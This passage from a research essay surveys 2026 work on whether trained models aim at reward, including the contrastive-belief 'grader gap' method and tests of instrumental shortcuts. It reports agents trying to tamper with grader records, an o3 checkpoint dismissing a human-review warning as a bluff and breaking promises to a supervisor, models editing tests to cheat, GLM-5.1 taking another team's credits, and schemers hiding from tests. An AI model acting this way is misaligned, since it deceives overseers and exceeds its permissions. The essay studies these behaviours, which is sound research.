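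The influence condition also applies when a grader judges how a model did its work. The second check that the agents imagined in July was such a grader, which would read the record of a run and reject a right answer reached in the wrong way. Agents that believed in it worked hard to make their records look acceptable, and METR counted at least 20% that showed a clear interest in tampering with them. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders use. Graders that judge method will have to keep relying on records the model can't reach, because once their judgments affect the reward, a clean-looking record will matter as much to the model's reward as a right answer.

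## 2026: testing whether trained models aim at the reward

The goal condition is that a system chooses its outputs because it expects them to earn the reward. What the ExploitGym agents wrote about their scorer in July 2026 is only weak evidence for this condition. The same month, researchers published a more direct test, which changes what a model believes its checker rewards.

### Habits instead of a goal

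Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known case against assuming that models aim at reward. Turner, who also worked on the power-seeking theorems, calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot was thinking about rubbish and bins when it earned the press, so training strengthens those thoughts. Later the robot may work out that the button changes its future behaviour. Turner sees no reason for it to press the button, because training has never strengthened a wish for button presses. It even has a reason not to, since a robot that came to care about the button would stop collecting rubbish.

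Turner rejects the obvious objection that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want it. Turner points out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and most people don't make that their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward in training, such as running to the right in CoinRun.

*when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to Turner's essay, reports the writer Gwern's objection that many reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner later limited the essay's scope to methods such as PPO. GRPO belongs to the same family, so the essay's argument applies to models trained with it, like R1-Zero.

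Two of Turner's caveats matter more for reasoning models. He had not analysed training that starts from a language model, which may already produce thoughts about graders that training could strengthen. He also allowed that many different tasks could strengthen thinking about reward, while habits specific to one task would be strengthened only by that task.

Even if Turner is right, a robot that plans ahead to keep rooms tidy still has a use for money and computing power. In a footnote, Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope as saying that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its values.

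### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* builds a toy model around the second caveat. In each attempt, the AI either reasons about what the checker rewards or just does the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and training makes the more successful one more common.

As a simplified example, suppose 1% of attempts begin by working out what the checker will accept, and these succeed 60% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the first approach by 60/40, or 1.5, it will be the more common approach after 12 rounds. But the ordinary approach gets nearly all the practice early on, and if its success rate reaches 60% before then, the first approach loses its advantage.

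Training on more kinds of task can favor reward-seeking, because thinking about the checker may carry over between tasks better than task-specific skill does. In the toy model, more varied training lets reward-seeking win out even when it is rarer at the start, and the variety needed grows roughly as a power of that initial rarity.

This result assumes that thinking about the checker helps on average, which depends on the tasks. Such thinking doesn't help a model calculate 47 × 86, where the checker accepts only the right product. It does help when the checker accepts something easier than the task, so flawed checkers may encourage reward-seeking as well as particular tricks. A commenter also noted that arithmetic is useful across many tasks without being reward-seeking, so broad usefulness isn't unique to thoughts about the checker.

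### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Researchers can distinguish a model that aims for the right answer from one that aims for the checker's approval only when the right answer differs from the one the checker approves. The simplest way to create such a case is to write it into the prompt.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes such a test on checkpoints of o3, copies saved during training and before any safety training. The instructions ask for one kind of number, odd or even, and a stray line of metadata hints that the other kind earns reward. A late checkpoint followed the hint more often than an early one or the released o3 did. It didn't follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". It could decode the hint even when it was written in Brainfuck, a notoriously unreadable programming language. When the prompt warned that a person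 would review the reasoning behind any disobedient answer, the model still sometimes disobeyed, often after deciding that the warning was a bluff.

Tests like this can miss a reward-seeking model, because one that recognises the test can look perfectly obedient. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published a way round this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed the model's beliefs through training instead of the prompt:

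1. They describe an imaginary world in which the checker prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the checker likes double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership likes single ones.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents on each authority's preference, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so there is no behaviour to imitate.
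3. The researchers train one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses double quotation marks.

The team's summary for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), calls the result the grader gap:

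grader gap = rate(G likes f, D likes not-f) − rate(G likes not-f, D likes f),

where "rate" is how often a copy's code has feature f, G is the checker and D is the other authority. If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero, and one that sides with the leadership has a negative gap.

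The method needs the second authority because models assume that authorities agree. In an early experiment with only one authority, a model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. Having two authorities that explicitly disagree rules out this inference.

A rate already near 0% or 100% can hardly change, so the researchers also measure the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate R with ln(R / (1 − R)) before subtracting.

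### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's training, again without safety training. They set the checker against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Between the early and late checkpoints, the average gap grew in the checker's favour against all three rivals. The gaps changed much less when the rivals were set against one another, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general. But the growth was clear on only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the others.

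A model sacrifices nothing by using quotation marks to satisfy a checker, so the researchers also tested a conflict over honesty. In this test, a model can finish a programming job only by using a tool it must promise a supervisor not to use. One copy had learned that the checker rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the checker rewards finishing | Promises broken if the checker rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
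|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint sided with the checker both times, since in the second condition it was the leadership that wanted the job finished. A test in which the model had to falsify a report to a regulator gave a similar result.

This is stronger evidence for the goal condition than the July attack, because the only planned difference between the copies was what they believed about the two authorities. The researchers found that the growth was not explained by later checkpoints absorbing documents better or reasoning for longer.

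### Testing the method on models with known aims

To check the measurement, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one each to please users, the checker and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the checker. The researchers blame weak training, partly because the original model already leaned that way. A measurement error in this direction could make a model look like a reward-seeker when it isn't. This matters less when comparing checkpoints, which would all share the same bias.

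A second check used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. For one style feature, averaged over the three rival authorities, the gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. This matches Redwood's impression that the training had affected Kimi K2.5 less. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

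The gap can't show why a model follows its checker. A model might seek approval for its own sake or to avoid retraining that would change its other aims. A milder possibility, at least for code style, is that the model treats an automatic checker as the best guide to good work and doesn't aim at reward at all.

A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents during the task. The upward trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. The released o3 followed the odd-or-even hint less often, but the discussion of that test left open how much of the drop came from safety training removing the tendency and how much came from it teaching the model to recognise such tests.

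Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding about a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation therefore seems to have helped the model get some of its reward, but this doesn't show that the model would choose reward over the task.

### What each kind of aim implies for resources

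Several aims could produce equally high scores in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses its title term for models that want reward, or want something close to it, such as reinforcement or deployment. It contrasts them with models driven by a patchwork of habits, and with schemers, which perform well in training to serve some further goal. These models differ in how far ahead they look and in when they would have a use for extra resources:

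| What drives the model | How far ahead it looks | When it would seek resources |
|---|---|---|
| Learned habits | As far as the habits happen to reach | In situations like those where doing so raised its score |
| Reward in this episode | To the end of what it takes to be the episode | When they would arrive in time to raise the score |
| Being reinforced or deployed | Through the next selection or deployment | When they would secure its place and developers wouldn't notice |
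| A long-term aim of its own | Without limit | Whenever the gain outweighs the risk of exposure |

In the second row, the outcome depends almost entirely on the length of the episode. Redwood Research defines an episode as all the actions that share a reward, which may include many separate conversations. A model that earns its reward after one short task has no time to acquire much, but one that treats an entire deployment as a single episode could have months.

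A model might care about even less than an episode. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action at step t is

G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, at most 1, discounts later rewards. When an attempt gets one reward at the end, with no discounting, every action has the same return. A model that cares only about the current action's return then behaves just like one that cares about the whole episode. If developers reward steps separately, the two can come apart. One action is very little to seize anything with, so the narrower aim may be safer.

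Redwood suggests telling some of these aims apart with "honest tests". Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own training on an isolated machine and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it expects the developers to replace it afterwards. A model that wants to be deployed or has long-term plans should refuse. The test works only if the model believes the offer, which may be hard to achieve, given that the o3 checkpoint dismissed a warning as a bluff.

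The odd-or-even test led to a dispute over whether the o3 checkpoint was a schemer or an episode-reward seeker. A commenter argued that no coherent schemer would reveal itself for such a small gain, so the checkpoint was probably close to an episode-reward seeker. The post's author replied that a model could reasonably expect such a small offence to have no serious consequences, and concluded that nobody could tell which kind of model it was.

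If developers keep removing models that fail such tests, they may end up with models that are better at hiding. This is Redwood's main reason for not taking comfort in how easy it is to spot a simple reward-seeker.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that many of these aims take few resources to satisfy. A developer can promise a model high reward as long as it appears to cooperate, much as Bostrom proposed with his secret keys. If the model trusts the promise, it loses most of its reason to take resources. A sufficiently capable model might still decide that taking control is the most reliable way to guarantee even a modest reward. Short-term aims may also become long-term. For example, one copy of a model could pick up an ambitious goal during a long task and pass it on to others through shared memory.

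### Looking for instrumental goals directly

Other researchers have looked for instrumental behaviour without first establishing what a model aims at. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, a 2025 paper by Yufei He and colleagues, asked whether models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 scenarios. In one, an AI is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt. Another model judges whether the response shows reasoning such as avoiding shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people.

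*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on these scenarios. The judge found instrumental reasoning in 25.0% of responses after tuning on examples and in 38.2% after training on preferences between pairs of answers. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in RLVR, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% after tuning on examples to 22.4% at the end. Both rates ended lower than they began, though one would expect them to rise if training on checked answers steadily produced instrumental goals.

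The results are weaker evidence than they appear because they depend on a single judge. A second judge agreed with the first 68.8% of the time on average, but a judge that never found anything would have agreed 68.3% of the time. The researchers also cut off responses at 1,024 tokens. If the model's reasoning grew longer during training, later checkpoints may have been cut off more often before proposing anything. The researchers also only asked the model what it would do, in scenarios that offered no resources that would help it earn a reward.

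*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested actions instead, giving ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer. Each task had an approved method and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. For example, an agent short of cloud credits could take some from another team, and an agent that needed graphics processors for a job could submit it through a higher-priority account. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

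The task about access to processors was the closest match to the old warnings. It and three other tasks together produced only 13 shortcuts in 960 runs.

Agents' use of the shortcut depended much more on whether it was useful than on pressure. They took the prohibited shortcut in 1.9% of runs when the approved method worked and in 17.6% when that method was blocked. Telling them that the stakes were critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in under 1% if it didn't. This is roughly what the doubt condition predicts.

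These results don't show what the agents were aiming at, because the shortcut would help an agent trying to finish the user's task as much as one trying to get a high score. Not every model took a shortcut, even when it needed one to finish the task. When the approved method was blocked and 500 credits were missing, GLM-5.1 took them from another team's budget and said the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished.
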